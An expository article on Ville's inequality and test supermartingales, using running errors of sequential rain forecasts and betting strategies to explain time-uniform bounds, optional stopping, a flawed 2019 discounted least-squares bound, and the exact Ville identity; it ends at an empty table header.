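# Ville's inequality and test supermartingales for bounding the errors of sequential forecasts

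## Sequential forecasts and the running sum of their errors

In sequential forecasting, the forecaster states an expected value for the next outcome, sees the outcome, and then forecasts the one after it. Weather services do this every day, and bookmakers do it before every match. A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Many forecasts have to be judged together, and the simplest way to do this is to add up their errors. If the forecasts are right, errors in one direction roughly cancel errors in the other, and probability theory addresses how far from zero the sum can still get.

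The main tool for bounding the running sum of errors is an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. It limits the probability that a gambler's fortune, in a game that gives the gambler no advantage, ever reaches a high multiple of the starting sum. It applies to forecasting because anyone who doubts a forecaster can bet at the odds the forecasts imply. Bounds from Ville's inequality hold on all days simultaneously, so people can check the record daily and stop when they please. Most textbook bounds hold only at a sample size chosen in advance.

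### One forecast a day

Suppose that each morning a forecaster announces a probability p_t that it will rain on day t. By evening the outcome y_t is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The day's error is y_t − p_t, and the running error after t days is

S_t = (y_1 − p_1) + (y_2 − p_2) + … + (y_t − p_t).

A positive S_t means that it has rained more often than the forecasts implied.

For concreteness, take a town where rain has probability 0.7 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry day, and where nothing else matters. A forecaster who knows this might have the following week, starting after a dry day:

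| Day | Day before | Forecast p_t | Outcome y_t | Error | Running error S_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | dry | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | dry | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | wet | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | wet | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | dry | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The filtration is the growing record of what is known after each round. F_t, the record after day t, contains at least the forecasts and outcomes so far, and may also contain any other information, such as barometer readings. The conditional expectation E[y_t | F_{t−1}] is the average value of y_t given the record before day t's outcome. Since y_t is 0 or 1, this is the probability of rain given that record. A quantity is predictable if the record before the outcome determines it. The forecast p_t and any bet placed in the morning are predictable, but the outcome y_t is not.

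A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. To see when the running error is one, take the conditional expectation of S_t. Yesterday's total S_{t−1} and today's forecast p_t are both fixed by then, so

E[S_t | F_{t−1}] = S_{t−1} + E[y_t | F_{t−1}] − p_t.

If p_t is the true conditional probability of rain, the last two terms cancel and S_t is a martingale. This condition is enough, so the argument holds in the example even though the days are dependent (wet days cluster) and the forecast jumps between 0.2 and 0.7.

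The condition is stricter than being right on average. In this town 40% of days are wet in the long run. A forecaster who says 0.4 every morning will match that frequency, but the running error is not a martingale, because the next error has expected value +0.3 after a wet day and −0.2 after a dry day. Errors of the same sign therefore tend to cluster, and they cancel less. Over 1,000 days the standard deviation of this forecaster's running error is about 27, against about 13 for the forecaster who looks at yesterday's weather.

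The true conditional probability also depends on the information it is conditioned on. A rain forecast can match the probability given past rainfall but not the probability given both past rainfall and barometer readings. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, deal with this by using two filtrations, a smaller one for what the forecasters can observe and a larger one that also includes the true probability behind each outcome.

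A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. If the two are always equal, the process is also a martingale. If the forecaster never understates the chance of rain, each day's error has an expected value of zero or less, so the running error is a supermartingale.

A stopping time is a rule for stopping that uses only what has been seen so far. "Stop on the first day that S_t reaches 10" is a stopping time. "Stop on the day when S_t is at its highest for the year" is not, because nobody can recognise that day until the year is over.

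The last definition is the one that leads to Ville. A test supermartingale M_t is a nonnegative supermartingale, under the hypothesis in question, that starts at 1. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, read it as the wealth of someone who bets against the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the forecasts are right, and a bettor with one unit of money can challenge it by multiplying the current wealth each day by

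1 + λ_t (y_t − p_t),

where λ_t is a predictable stake, positive for a bet on rain and negative for a bet on a dry day, and small enough that the factor cannot go below zero. If the forecasts are right, each factor has conditional expectation 1, so wealth is a martingale and no stopping rule can push its expected value above 1.

A bettor playing against the lazy forecaster could set λ_t = 1 after wet days and −1 after dry ones. After a wet day, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.6 if it rains again and by 0.6 if it does not. This bet is fair at the stated probability of 0.4 (0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1), but at the true probability of 0.7 the expected factor is 1.3. Bets after dry days are favourable too, and the strategy doubles the bettor's money about every six days in the long run. That growth is evidence against the forecasts, even though they have the overall frequency of rain right.

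### Two questions about the same sum

People ask two different things of a running error, and it is easy to run them together. To separate them, let r_t stand for the true conditional probability of rain on day t, whatever the forecaster said. The running error then splits into two parts:

S_t = [sum of (y_i − r_i)] + [sum of (r_i − p_i)].

The sum of y_i − r_i is due to chance alone, and by the same calculation as before it is a martingale whether or not the forecasts are accurate. The sum of r_i − p_i is the forecaster's accumulated bias.

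One question is how far S_t can stray from zero if the forecasts are right. The bias part is then zero, so S_t is all chance. Someone testing a forecaster starts from this assumption and rejects it if S_t strays further than chance plausibly allows. The tester also knows the variance of each day's error, because under this assumption the forecasts fix it at p_t(1 − p_t).

The other question is how large the average bias of the forecasts has been, if they may be wrong. The average bias is the accumulated bias divided by t. Its natural estimate is S_t / t, which differs from it only by the chance part divided by t. So if the chance part stays between −u(t) and u(t) on every day, the average bias lies within u(t)/t of S_t / t on every day. Statisticians call a sequence of intervals with this property a confidence sequence. Because we no longer assume the forecasts are right, r_t is unknown,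 and so is the variance. We have to estimate the variance or use its largest possible value, 1/4 per day.

The average bias can be bounded even if it changes over time. *Time-Uniform, Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) gives bounds for a running average of conditional means, without requiring the observations to be independent or to share a common mean. In Choe and Ramdas's forecasting game, the true probability may vary arbitrarily from round to round, even in response to the forecast.

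However, biases can cancel in an average. The lazy forecaster's daily bias is +0.3 after wet days and −0.2 after dry days, and because 40% of days are wet, the average is zero. An interval for the average bias will never detect these biases, whereas the bettor of the previous section would quickly make a lot of money from them.

### What goes wrong when someone looks every day

When the forecasts are right, their errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The accumulated variance V_t is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over the first t days. If the forecaster rightly says 0.5 every day, V_t is t/4, and by the central limit theorem S_t is roughly normal for large t. On a single such day picked in advance, S_t lies within 1.96 √V_t of zero with probability about 95%, which on day 100 is within 9.8.

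This is a fixed-time bound. For each day t, the probability that S_t is outside the limits on that day is at most the error level α, here 5%. A time-uniform bound is stronger because the probability that S_t is ever outside the limits is at most α. The practical difference is large. Howard and colleagues show that a time-uniform guarantee is equivalent to a guarantee at every stopping time, and even at a day that someone picks after seeing the whole record. A fixed-time bound doesn't provide this guarantee, because each day brings another chance of a false alarm and these chances accumulate.

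False alarms accumulate more slowly than they would if the days were independent, because S_t on day 101 is nearly the same as on day 100, but they still accumulate quickly. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post from Statistics in Seattle, simulates a fair coin tested at the 5% level after every toss. A false alarm had occurred in about 17% of runs by toss 50, 23% by toss 100 and 26% by toss 150. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, contains a larger simulation in which two groups of pupils do not really differ and an analyst compares them 100 times as the groups grow from 10 to 1,000 pupils each. The analyst found a "significant" difference at least once in 37.6% of 20,000 replications, while a single test at the end found one in 5.1%.

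The error rate can be corrected if the number of looks is known beforehand. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the statistician McPherson calculated in one scenario that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at a level of 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. This works for a clinical trial whose protocol sets the number of looks, but it is less useful for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts have no planned end.

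Howard and colleagues simulated the open-ended version of the problem. They drew values of +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is the fair-coin running error with each step doubled, and followed each sequence for up to 100,000 draws. At every draw they computed four 95% intervals for the mean. Two were fixed-time intervals: the usual normal interval and a wider one from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normal approximation. The other two were confidence sequences. Over 10,000 replications, they recorded how often each kind of interval had missed the true mean at least once so far. For the confidence sequences, the probability of ever missing is guaranteed to be at most 5%. The fixed-time intervals have no such guarantee, and the share of replications with at least one miss grows as the draws continue. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) cites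 the figure from this simulation as showing that the miss rate of fixed-time intervals will grow to 1 under indefinite monitoring, but that result follows from a theorem and cannot be shown by a finite simulation.

The theorem is the law of the iterated logarithm, which gives the size of the largest swings of a sum like S_t. If the forecasts are right and V_t grows without limit, then with probability 1

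lim sup S_t / √(2 V_t log log V_t) = 1,

where the logarithms are natural. In words, S_t comes back again and again, for ever, to within any chosen percentage of the curve √(2 V_t log log V_t), and it exceeds the curve by any chosen percentage only finitely often. The same holds below zero with the signs reversed.

This curve and the normal limit of 1.96 √V_t both contain √V_t, but the curve's multiplier, √(2 log log V_t), increases without bound, though very slowly. It passes 1.96 when V_t is about 920, which for forecasts of 0.5 is around day 3,700. From then on, the curve that S_t must keep approaching lies outside the normal limits, so S_t is certain to cross them infinitely often. Replacing 1.96 with a larger constant only delays this. With a constant of 3, the curve overtakes the limits when V_t is about 10^39, which no forecaster could reach in a lifetime. S_t can cross the normal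 limits before the curve does, and in the simulations above many paths cross them long before day 3,700.

Fischer and Glynn (2026), in *On the Proportion of Time that a Conventional Confidence Interval Covers*, use a logarithmic time scale that makes it easier to see why the false alarms keep coming. They work with Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of sums like S_t. When Brownian motion is divided by its standard deviation and plotted against the logarithm of time, its statistical behaviour is the same in every era. The stretch from day 1,000 to day 10,000 therefore offers about as much opportunity for a crossing as the stretch from day 10,000 to day 100,000. In the long run, for Brownian motion, each tenfold lengthening of the record removes about a quarter of the paths that had stayed within 1.96 standard deviations.

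Fischer and Glynn found that a conventional 95% interval is right 95% of the time on average. But the share of time it is right differs from one long record to another, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points, and does not settle down as the record grows. Most records do better than 95%, and a few spend long periods outside the interval. The 95% coverage therefore holds for someone who consults the interval on a day fixed in advance, but not for someone who stops at the first crossing, because a crossing will eventually occur if the record continues long enough.

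Statisticians have complained about this habit since at least 1940, when William Feller noticed it in studies of extra-sensory perception, according to Ramdas and colleagues. The complaints have had little effect. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

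## Ville's inequality: statement, proof and conditions

Daily checking defeats the normal limits on the running error, but a limit on the wealth of someone betting against the forecasts can survive it. If M_t is a test supermartingale, Ville's inequality is that for every b ≥ 1,

P(M_t ≥ b for some t) ≤ 1/b.

A person who starts with one unit, bets at fair odds and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, however long the betting lasts. To test a forecaster at error level α, we set b = 1/α and reject the forecasts if wealth ever reaches b. If the process starts at a value other than 1, the bound is E[M_0]/b. According to Ramdas and colleagues, Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who keeps playing to win the casino's whole capital will probably never succeed.

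### The proof

Let τ be the first time that M_t ≥ b, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. In the proof, the bettor stops betting at τ. Wealth then stays fixed at or above b, so checking it once at a later time shows whether it ever reached b. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) sketches this argument informally, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives a full version in the order below. Fix a horizon N, and let M_{τ∧N} be the bettor's wealth at time τ or N, whichever comes first.

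1. Stopping cannot raise expected wealth. On day t the bettor's wealth changes by M_t − M_{t−1} if the bettor is still playing, and by zero otherwise. The record F_{t−1} already determines which of these applies, so the expected change given that record is at most zero. Adding up the N days gives E[M_{τ∧N}] ≤ 1. This is the optional stopping theorem for a finite horizon.
2. If τ ≤ N, the bettor's wealth at the horizon is at least b. If not, it is at least 0. Hence E[M_{τ∧N}] ≥ b × P(τ ≤ N).
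3. Together these give P(τ ≤ N) ≤ 1/b for every N.
4. As N grows, the event τ ≤ N grows too, and its limit is the event that τ is finite. The probabilities converge accordingly, so P(τ < ∞) ≤ 1/b.

Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, proves the inequality directly over an infinite horizon. This proof is shorter, but it needs a convergence theorem to ensure that the wealth of a bettor who never stops converges to a limit.

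### Why frequent looks cost nothing

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random variable with mean at most 1 reaches b with probability at most 1/b. Applying this to M_t gives a bound for one fixed day. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for infinitely many days together, so a tester who wants a 5% error level can use a wealth threshold of 20 however long the test runs. A union bound, which adds up the daily probabilities, gives 1,000/b over 1,000 days and would require a threshold of 20,000. Ville's threshold is lower because the proof in effect applies Markov's inequality only once, to the frozen wealth M_{τ∧N}, which is at least b if wealth reaches b on any of the first N days.

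Howard and colleagues' equivalence between time-uniform guarantees and guarantees at every stopping time is easy to check here. If wealth is at least b at a given stopping time, then it has reached b, and by Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most 1/b. Conversely, applying the stopping-time guarantee at the first time wealth reaches b gives Ville's inequality.

Since the guarantee also covers days picked with hindsight, a tester can use the highest wealth so far, even if the bettor has since lost most of it. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) shows that the reciprocal of this running maximum is a p-value. If wealth peaked at 40, the tester may report a p-value of 1/40.

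### A bet that attains the bound

Suppose the forecaster correctly says 0.5 before each toss of a fair coin, and the bettor stakes everything on heads every time. In the earlier notation, λ_t = 2, so each toss either doubles the bettor's wealth or reduces it to 0. The bettor reaches the target of 8 only if the first three tosses are all heads, which has probability exactly 1/8.

At N = 3 the bettor has 8 units with probability 1/8 and nothing otherwise, so expected wealth is exactly 1 and every inequality in the proof holds with equality. Equality requires a fair bet, a process that lands exactly on the target, and failed paths that end at zero. If the target is 10, the bettor has to reach 16, which happens with probability 1/16, below the bound of 1/10. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) includes a lemma asserting equality for every nonnegative martingale that tends to zero.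 The doubling bet with a target of 10 is a counterexample, so the lemma also needs a condition that rules out jumping past the target.

The same bet shows that Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching a given wealth, but not the expected maximum wealth. If the bettor never stops, the maximum is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected maximum, which is therefore infinite, although the probability of ever reaching 8 is still 1/8.

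### Borrowing

Now let the bettor stake one unit on heads at each toss, with unlimited credit. Wealth starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 at each toss, so it is a simple random walk. It is still a martingale, but it eventually reaches every level, including 8, with probability 1.

The proof fails at the second step, which requires wealth to be at least zero on paths that have not crossed. After 100 tosses, about 48% of paths have reached 8. The other 52% have an average wealth of about −5.6, which keeps expected wealth at 1.

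A limit on credit restores a bound. If wealth can never fall below −K, then wealth plus K is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 + K, and it has to reach 8 + K. Ville's inequality gives a probability of at most (1 + K)/(8 + K). For the bettor who stakes one unit at a time and stops when credit runs out, this is the exact probability:

| Credit limit K | Probability of reaching 8 |
| --- | --- |
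| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 61.1% |
| 100 | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

Ville's inequality cannot bound the running forecast error S_t directly, because S_t has no lower bound. For a fair coin forecast at 0.5, for example, S_t is a simple random walk with steps of one half. We first have to build a nonnegative process from S_t that is large whenever S_t is large.

### Favourable odds

A submartingale is a process whose expected next value is at least its present value. Ville's inequality does not hold for submartingales because they can drift upwards. For example, the deterministic process M_t = 1 + t eventually exceeds every level.

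If the lazy forecaster's 0.4 were the true probability of rain each day, the wealth of the bettor who looks at yesterday's weather would be a martingale, with at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Under the true probabilities, it is a submartingale and reaches 20 with probability 1, typically within a month. The test can detect a bad forecaster because Ville's inequality, which limits false alarms when the forecasts are right, fails when they are wrong.

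For a nonnegative submartingale, Doob's inequality still limits the probability of reaching b by day N to at most E[M_N]/b. But E[M_N] can increase with N, so this may give no useful bound over an unlimited period.

### A new bettor every day

The easiest condition to overlook is that M_t must be a single process. Suppose a new bettor arrives each day with one unit and stakes it on a fair bet that pays 20 with probability 1/20. Each bettor's expected wealth is 1, and Markov's inequality applies to each. But the bets are independent, so after 14 days it is more likely than not that at least one bettor has reached 20. The sequence of their results is not a supermartingale, because a new bettor's expected wealth is 1 even if yesterday's bettor went broke.

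Experts have made this mistake in a less obvious setting. Wu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*, found it in a bound that Russac, Vernade and Cappé published in 2019. Discounted least squares is a method for estimating something that changes over time, and it gives old observations less weight. In the simplest case the accumulated error is a discounted sum

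D_t = γ D_{t−1} + η_t,

where η_t is the newest error and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The 2019 bound places D_t between limits that level off as t grows, and it supposedly holds at all times at once with probability 1 − δ.

Wu's counterexample uses independent, normally distributed errors. If D_t stays between −C and C forever, then every error η_t = D_t − γ D_{t−1} must lie between −(1 + γ)C and (1 + γ)C. A normal error falls outside that range with some probability q > 0, so m errors in a row stay inside it with probability (1 − q)^m. This tends to zero as m grows, so D_t eventually leaves the range from −C to C with probability 1.

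With γ = 0.9, errors with variance 1, an error level of 5% and a regularisation constant of 1 (which stabilises the estimate when there are few data), the limits level off at about ±7.0, or just over three standard deviations of D_t. In one late round chosen in advance, D_t is outside these limits with probability about 0.2%, but over 10,000 rounds it will be outside them in about 23 rounds on average.

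The faulty proof starts from a sound method. For each fixed stake x there is a test supermartingale M_t(x), the wealth of someone who bets with that stake throughout. A bettor who doesn't know which stake is best can divide the opening unit among many of them, in proportions given by a density h(x). The total, ∫ M_t(x) h(x) dx, is again a test supermartingale. With discounting, however, the density changes from day to day. Each day's total then belongs to a different bettor, who divided the opening unit differently. The supermartingale property of each M_t(x) gives

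E[∫ M_t(x) h_t(x) dx | F_{t−1}] ≤ ∫ M_{t−1}(x) h_t(x) dx,

but the right-hand side is not yesterday's total, which uses h_{t−1}.

Russac and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem with a stopping time. They drew a random stake z_t for each day and applied optional stopping to M_t(z_t). But optional stopping covers a bettor whose stake is the same whichever day the stop comes, while M_t(z_t) uses z_5 if the stop comes on day 5 and z_6 if it comes on day 6, so it need not be a supermartingale.

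The 2019 bound is still valid on any single day fixed in advance, by Markov's inequality. To cover a known horizon of T days, one can apply it at level δ/T and take a union bound, which adds 2 log T under a square root. In the numerical example with T = 10,000, this widens the limits from about ±7.0 to ±12.8. With no fixed horizon, Wu gives day t a share 1/(2t(1 + log t)²) of the error level. These shares add up to at most 1, and the limits then grow roughly like √(log t). Wu also proves that any valid limits that never narrow must grow at least this fast, up to a constant factor, so the original bound cannot hold for all days at once.

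Wu lists seven later papers that use the faulty bound directly. Their algorithms may still be correct, and where only the width of the limits needs correcting, the performance guarantees change by logarithmic factors. An early version of a paper that Wu co-wrote contained the same error. The supermartingale argument still holds for weighted observations if each weight is predictable and never changes afterwards.

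### What can be relaxed

The proof uses the supermartingale property only to show that expected wealth at a stopping time is at most 1. Ville's inequality therefore also holds for any e-process, which is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as the smallest wealth among many bettors, each playing against one of the distributions. The smallest wealth can reach b only if the wealth of the bettor playing against the true distribution also reaches b.

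The floor at zero can also move. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, consider a supermartingale with a credit limit f(t) and a target g(t), neither of which ever decreases. If M_t ≥ −f(t) at all times and the starting expectation m is between −f(0) and g(0), the probability that M_t ever reaches g(t) is at most

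1 − [(g(0) − m) / (g(0) + f(0))] × ∏ [(g(t) + f(t−1)) / (g(t) + f(t))],

where the product runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a constant limit K, a constant target of 8 and m = 1, every factor in the product is 1 and the formula reduces to (1 + K)/(8 + K), as in the table above. With no credit at all it is Ville's inequality.

A process that Koolen and colleagues call the floor-hugger attains this bound. It stays at its credit limit, and whenever the limit is extended, it bets all the new credit on one jump to the target. Each factor in the product is the probability that one of these jumps fails. In the classical case, the worst process makes a single all-or-nothing attempt, which is why Ville's bound is no looser than Markov's. A growing credit limit allows repeated attempts, and the formula corrects for them exactly.

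The target has to grow faster than the credit. If the credit grows without limit and the target grows only in proportion to it, the bound is 1, which is useless. A target that grows roughly as the square of the credit is more than enough. For a process that starts at 0 with no credit, the target (f(t) + 19.5)² − f(t) keeps the probability of success to about 5%. When the credit reaches 10, this target is about 860.

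Koolen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is not strictly more general than Ville's, since they prove it by applying Ville's inequality to an auxiliary nonnegative supermartingale. But they found this auxiliary process only after they had the answer, and it depends on the future values of both curves. It would have been hard to guess, so the theorem is still useful in practice.

The remaining assumption is that the starting expectation is finite. It fails for a bettor who puts the same amount on every possible stake along an infinite line, and so needs infinite capital. Herbert Robbins showed in 1970 that such a bettor's wealth still obeys a bound once data have come in. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales*, prove it for nonnegative supermartingales in general:

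P(M_t ≥ b for some t ≥ m) ≤ E[min(M_m, b)] / b,

where m is now the day from which counting starts. The bound treats paths that are already at b or above on day m as having crossed, and it applies the ordinary inequality to the rest. Capping wealth at b makes the expectation finite.

In one of Wang and Ramdas's examples, a process starts at the absolute value of a Cauchy random variable, and each round multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The starting value has such heavy tails that the process has an infinite mean at every time, yet the process tends to zero with probability 1. The ordinary bound is infinite and therefore useless, but the extended bound on the probability is about 12.7% for ever reaching 20 and 3.6% for ever reaching 100.

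### Ville's thesis and Doob's acknowledgement

Ville's work on gambling grew out of a dispute over what probability means. Richard von Mises had defined it as the limiting frequency of an event in an infinite sequence of trials, provided that no rule for selecting trials based on earlier results could change the limit. Abraham Wald made this definition consistent by allowing only countably many rules. Ville learned of these ideas at Karl Menger's mathematical colloquium in Vienna and found a gap in them, which he describes in a 1955 account of his career, later translated as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (Ville, 2009). Some sequences satisfy all the permitted rules even though their frequency approaches its limit from only one side, and such sequences have probability zero under ordinary probability theory.

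Ville saw that a selection rule is a crude gambling system in which the player chooses only whether to bet on each round. He allowed the player to vary the stakes as well. For any set of sequences with probability zero, some strategy then makes the player infinitely rich on every sequence in the set. Gamblers already called their systems martingales, and Ville adopted the word. *The education of Jean André Ville* (Shafer, 2009) follows his life up to his thesis defence in 1939 and reports that most of his contributions were then forgotten for decades.

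Doob developed the theory of martingales and rebuilt large parts of probability on it, and mathematical folklore gave him the credit for them. Crépel (2009), in *Jean Ville's recollections, in 1984 and 1985, concerning his work on martingales*, points out that Doob never claimed to have been first. His first article on the subject, *Regularity properties of certain families of chance variables* (1940), refers to Ville's thesis, and in 1949 he wrote that although many authors had derived properties of martingales, "Ville was the first to study them systematically". In Crépel's reading, chapter V of the thesis is apparently the first place where the definition, the name and a limit theorem appear together. The inequality still goes by both names. *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) cites page 35 of Ville's 1939 work for it and adds in a footnote that people commonly attribute it to Doob.

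## The gap between Ville's bound and the true crossing probability

A tester who rejects a forecaster when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting good forecasts. The true chance is usually lower, so a lower threshold could catch bad forecasters sooner while keeping the chance of rejecting good ones within 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference between the bound and the true chance.

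### The exact identity

The proof of Ville's inequality follows the bettor's wealth until τ, the first time it reaches b, or until the horizon N, whichever comes first. It loses precision by bounding the expected wealth at that time by 1, and by treating the wealth as exactly b on every path that reaches b and as zero on every other path. Using the exact amounts instead gives an equation.

Start with expected wealth. If the odds are unfavourable, the bettor expects to lose a little on each day of play. Let D_N be the total of these expected losses up to the crossing or the horizon, which de la Peña and colleagues call the predictable decrease. Then

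E[M_{τ∧N}] = 1 − D_N.

Now split the same expectation according to whether wealth has reached b. A path that has crossed is worth b plus the overshoot, M_τ − b, and a path that has not crossed is worth M_N. Let O_N be the expected overshoot, with uncrossed paths counting as zero, and let R_N be the expected wealth on uncrossed paths, with crossed paths counting as zero. Then

E[M_{τ∧N}] = b × P(τ ≤ N) + O_N + R_N.

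Equating the two expressions gives

1 = b × P(τ ≤ N) + O_N + D_N + R_N.

All four terms are nonnegative, so dropping the last three gives Ville's inequality. The gap between 1/b and the true crossing probability is exactly (O_N + D_N + R_N)/b.

In de la Peña and colleagues' smallest example, the bettor makes one bet and ends with 4 units with probability 0.1, 1 unit with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.6. Expected wealth after the bet is 0.7, and the target is 3.

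| Term | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target × crossing probability | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected overshoot | (4 − 3) × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predictable decrease | 1 − 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wealth left on uncrossed paths | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |

The true crossing probability is 1/10, while Ville's bound is 1/3.

For the doubling bet on a fair coin, the gap comes entirely from overshoot. With a target of 5, the bettor's wealth goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, so it reaches the target only after three heads in a row. The probability of this is 1/8, while Ville's bound is 1/5. The first term of the identity is 5 × 1/8 = 5/8, and the overshoot of 3 units contributes the remaining 3 × 1/8 = 3/8.

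Predictable decrease appears when the hypothesis allows the odds to be worse than fair. Suppose the hypothesis is that the forecaster never understates the chance of rain. The forecaster says 0.5 every day, it rains each day independently with probability 0.25, and the bettor stakes everything on rain each day. Wealth reaches 4 if the first two days are wet, which has probability 1/16, while Ville's bound is 1/4. There is no overshoot, and D_N is 3/4.

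This loss can be severe. If B_t is Brownian motion, exp(B_t − t/2) is the wealth from a fair bet and reaches b with probability exactly 1/b. A tester who assumes twice the true variance would use exp(B_t − t) instead, which reaches b with probability 1/b². A 5% test with a threshold of 20 then has an actual error rate of 1/400, and a threshold of √20, or about 4.5, would have been enough to keep the error rate at 5%.

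As N grows, the crossing probability, O_N and D_N never decrease, so R_N never increases. The identity also holds in the limit, where R_N becomes the expected final wealth on paths that never cross. This limit can equal the whole initial unit of wealth. For example, if a bettor makes one fair bet that leaves a random amount between 0 and 2 and then stops, wealth never reaches a threshold of 3, so the whole unit stays in R_N.

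### Money the bettor never risks

A known positive floor under the bettor's wealth improves the bound. As with the credit limit earlier, we can shift the process, this time by subtracting the floor ε, and apply Ville's inequality to what is left:

P(M_t ≥ b for some t) ≤ (1 − ε)/(b − ε).

A process that starts at 1 and always stays above 1/2 reaches 2 with probability at most (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, whereas Ville's bound is 1/2. In the identity, R_N is at least ε times the probability of not crossing, because the process is still at least ε on every path that has not crossed.

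This is Koolen and colleagues' formula for a constant credit limit, with the limit set to −1/2. The bettor keeps half a unit in reserve and gambles with the other half. To bring total wealth to 2, the gambled half must triple from 0.5 to 1.5, which has probability at most 1/3. A tester loses nothing by ignoring the reserve and applying Ville's inequality to the money at risk.

### How large the gap is

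Ramdas and colleagues call Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice and say people often treat overshoot as a second-order effect. The examples from de la Peña and colleagues support this for small bets but not large ones.

Two of the examples test a forecaster who says 0.5 before every toss of a coin. A bettor who suspects that the true probability of heads is 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.8 after heads and by 0.2 after tails. One who suspects 0.6 uses factors of 1.2 and 0.8. (Both processes are likelihood ratios, a kind of bet discussed later.)

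Another example concerns waiting times with an exponential distribution. The hypothesis is that they average 1, and the bettor suspects an average of 1.25.

The last example tests whether data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The test ranks each new observation among those so far and turns the rank into a number u between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and uniform. The bettor divides one unit equally among three accounts, and each round multiplies them by 1/2 + u, 3/2 − u and 1. The first account gains when u is above 1/2, the second gains when u is below 1/2, and the third holds money that is not bet. In each round the bettor also pools 1% of every account and divides the pool equally among the three. De la Peña and colleagues estimated the terms for this test from a million simulated paths.

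All the tests are fair bets under their hypotheses, so D_N is zero. With a threshold of 20, the other terms are:

| Test | Horizon | 20 × crossing probability | Overshoot | Left on uncrossed paths | Crossing probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin, suspected 0.9 | 50 tosses | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.0004 | 3.5% |
| Coin, suspected 0.6 | 150 tosses | 0.589 | 0.050 | 0.361 | 2.9% |
| Waiting times | none | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 4.0% |
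| Exchangeability | 200 rounds | 0.506 | 0.065 | 0.429 | 2.5% |
| Exchangeability | 2,000 rounds | 0.885 | 0.112 | 0.003 | 4.4% |

The bettor who suspects 0.9 makes large bets and so overshoots the threshold of 20 by a lot. Five heads in a row bring wealth to 18.9, and a sixth brings it to 34.0. The bettor who suspects 0.6 can never cross the threshold with wealth above 24, because wealth just before the crossing is below 20 and a head increases it by only a fifth. Most of the gap in that test comes from stopping at toss 150, when many paths still have wealth that could later have grown past the threshold.

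For a likelihood ratio, R_N is also the probability that the test misses a bad forecast, even though R_N is calculated assuming a fair coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the bettor fails to reach 20 within 150 tosses with probability 0.361, so the test's power against that coin is 0.639.

The crossing probability in the waiting-time example can be calculated exactly because exponential waiting times are memoryless. The last wait exceeds the length needed for wealth to cross by an amount whose distribution doesn't depend on that length. With a threshold of 20, wealth therefore averages 25 at the crossing, and the crossing probability is 1/25.

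### Thresholds below 20

A tester can use this gap to gain power by lowering the threshold. In the waiting-time example, a threshold of 16 has an error rate of exactly 5%, however long the test runs. If the bettor's suspicion is right, this lower threshold cuts the expected number of observations from 120.9 to 112.5.

Most tests have no such formula, and a computation can follow them only to some finite horizon. The identity still limits what can happen afterwards. At time N the uncrossed paths hold R_N in expected wealth, and if we apply Ville's inequality from that point on, the probability that they ever cross is at most R_N/b. Hence

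P(τ ≤ N) ≤ P(τ < ∞) ≤ P(τ ≤ N) + R_N/b.

If the upper limit is at most 5%, the threshold is valid forever, even though the computation stopped at N. For the exchangeability test with a threshold of 20, the lower and upper limits after 200 rounds are about 2.5% and 4.7%, so the threshold can be lowered. De la Peña and colleagues lowered it until the upper limit reached 5%. They also computed even lower thresholds, for which the probability of crossing by the horizon is 5%, but these don't guarantee a 5% bound beyond the horizon.

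| Test | Computed to | Threshold valid only to that horizon | Threshold valid for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
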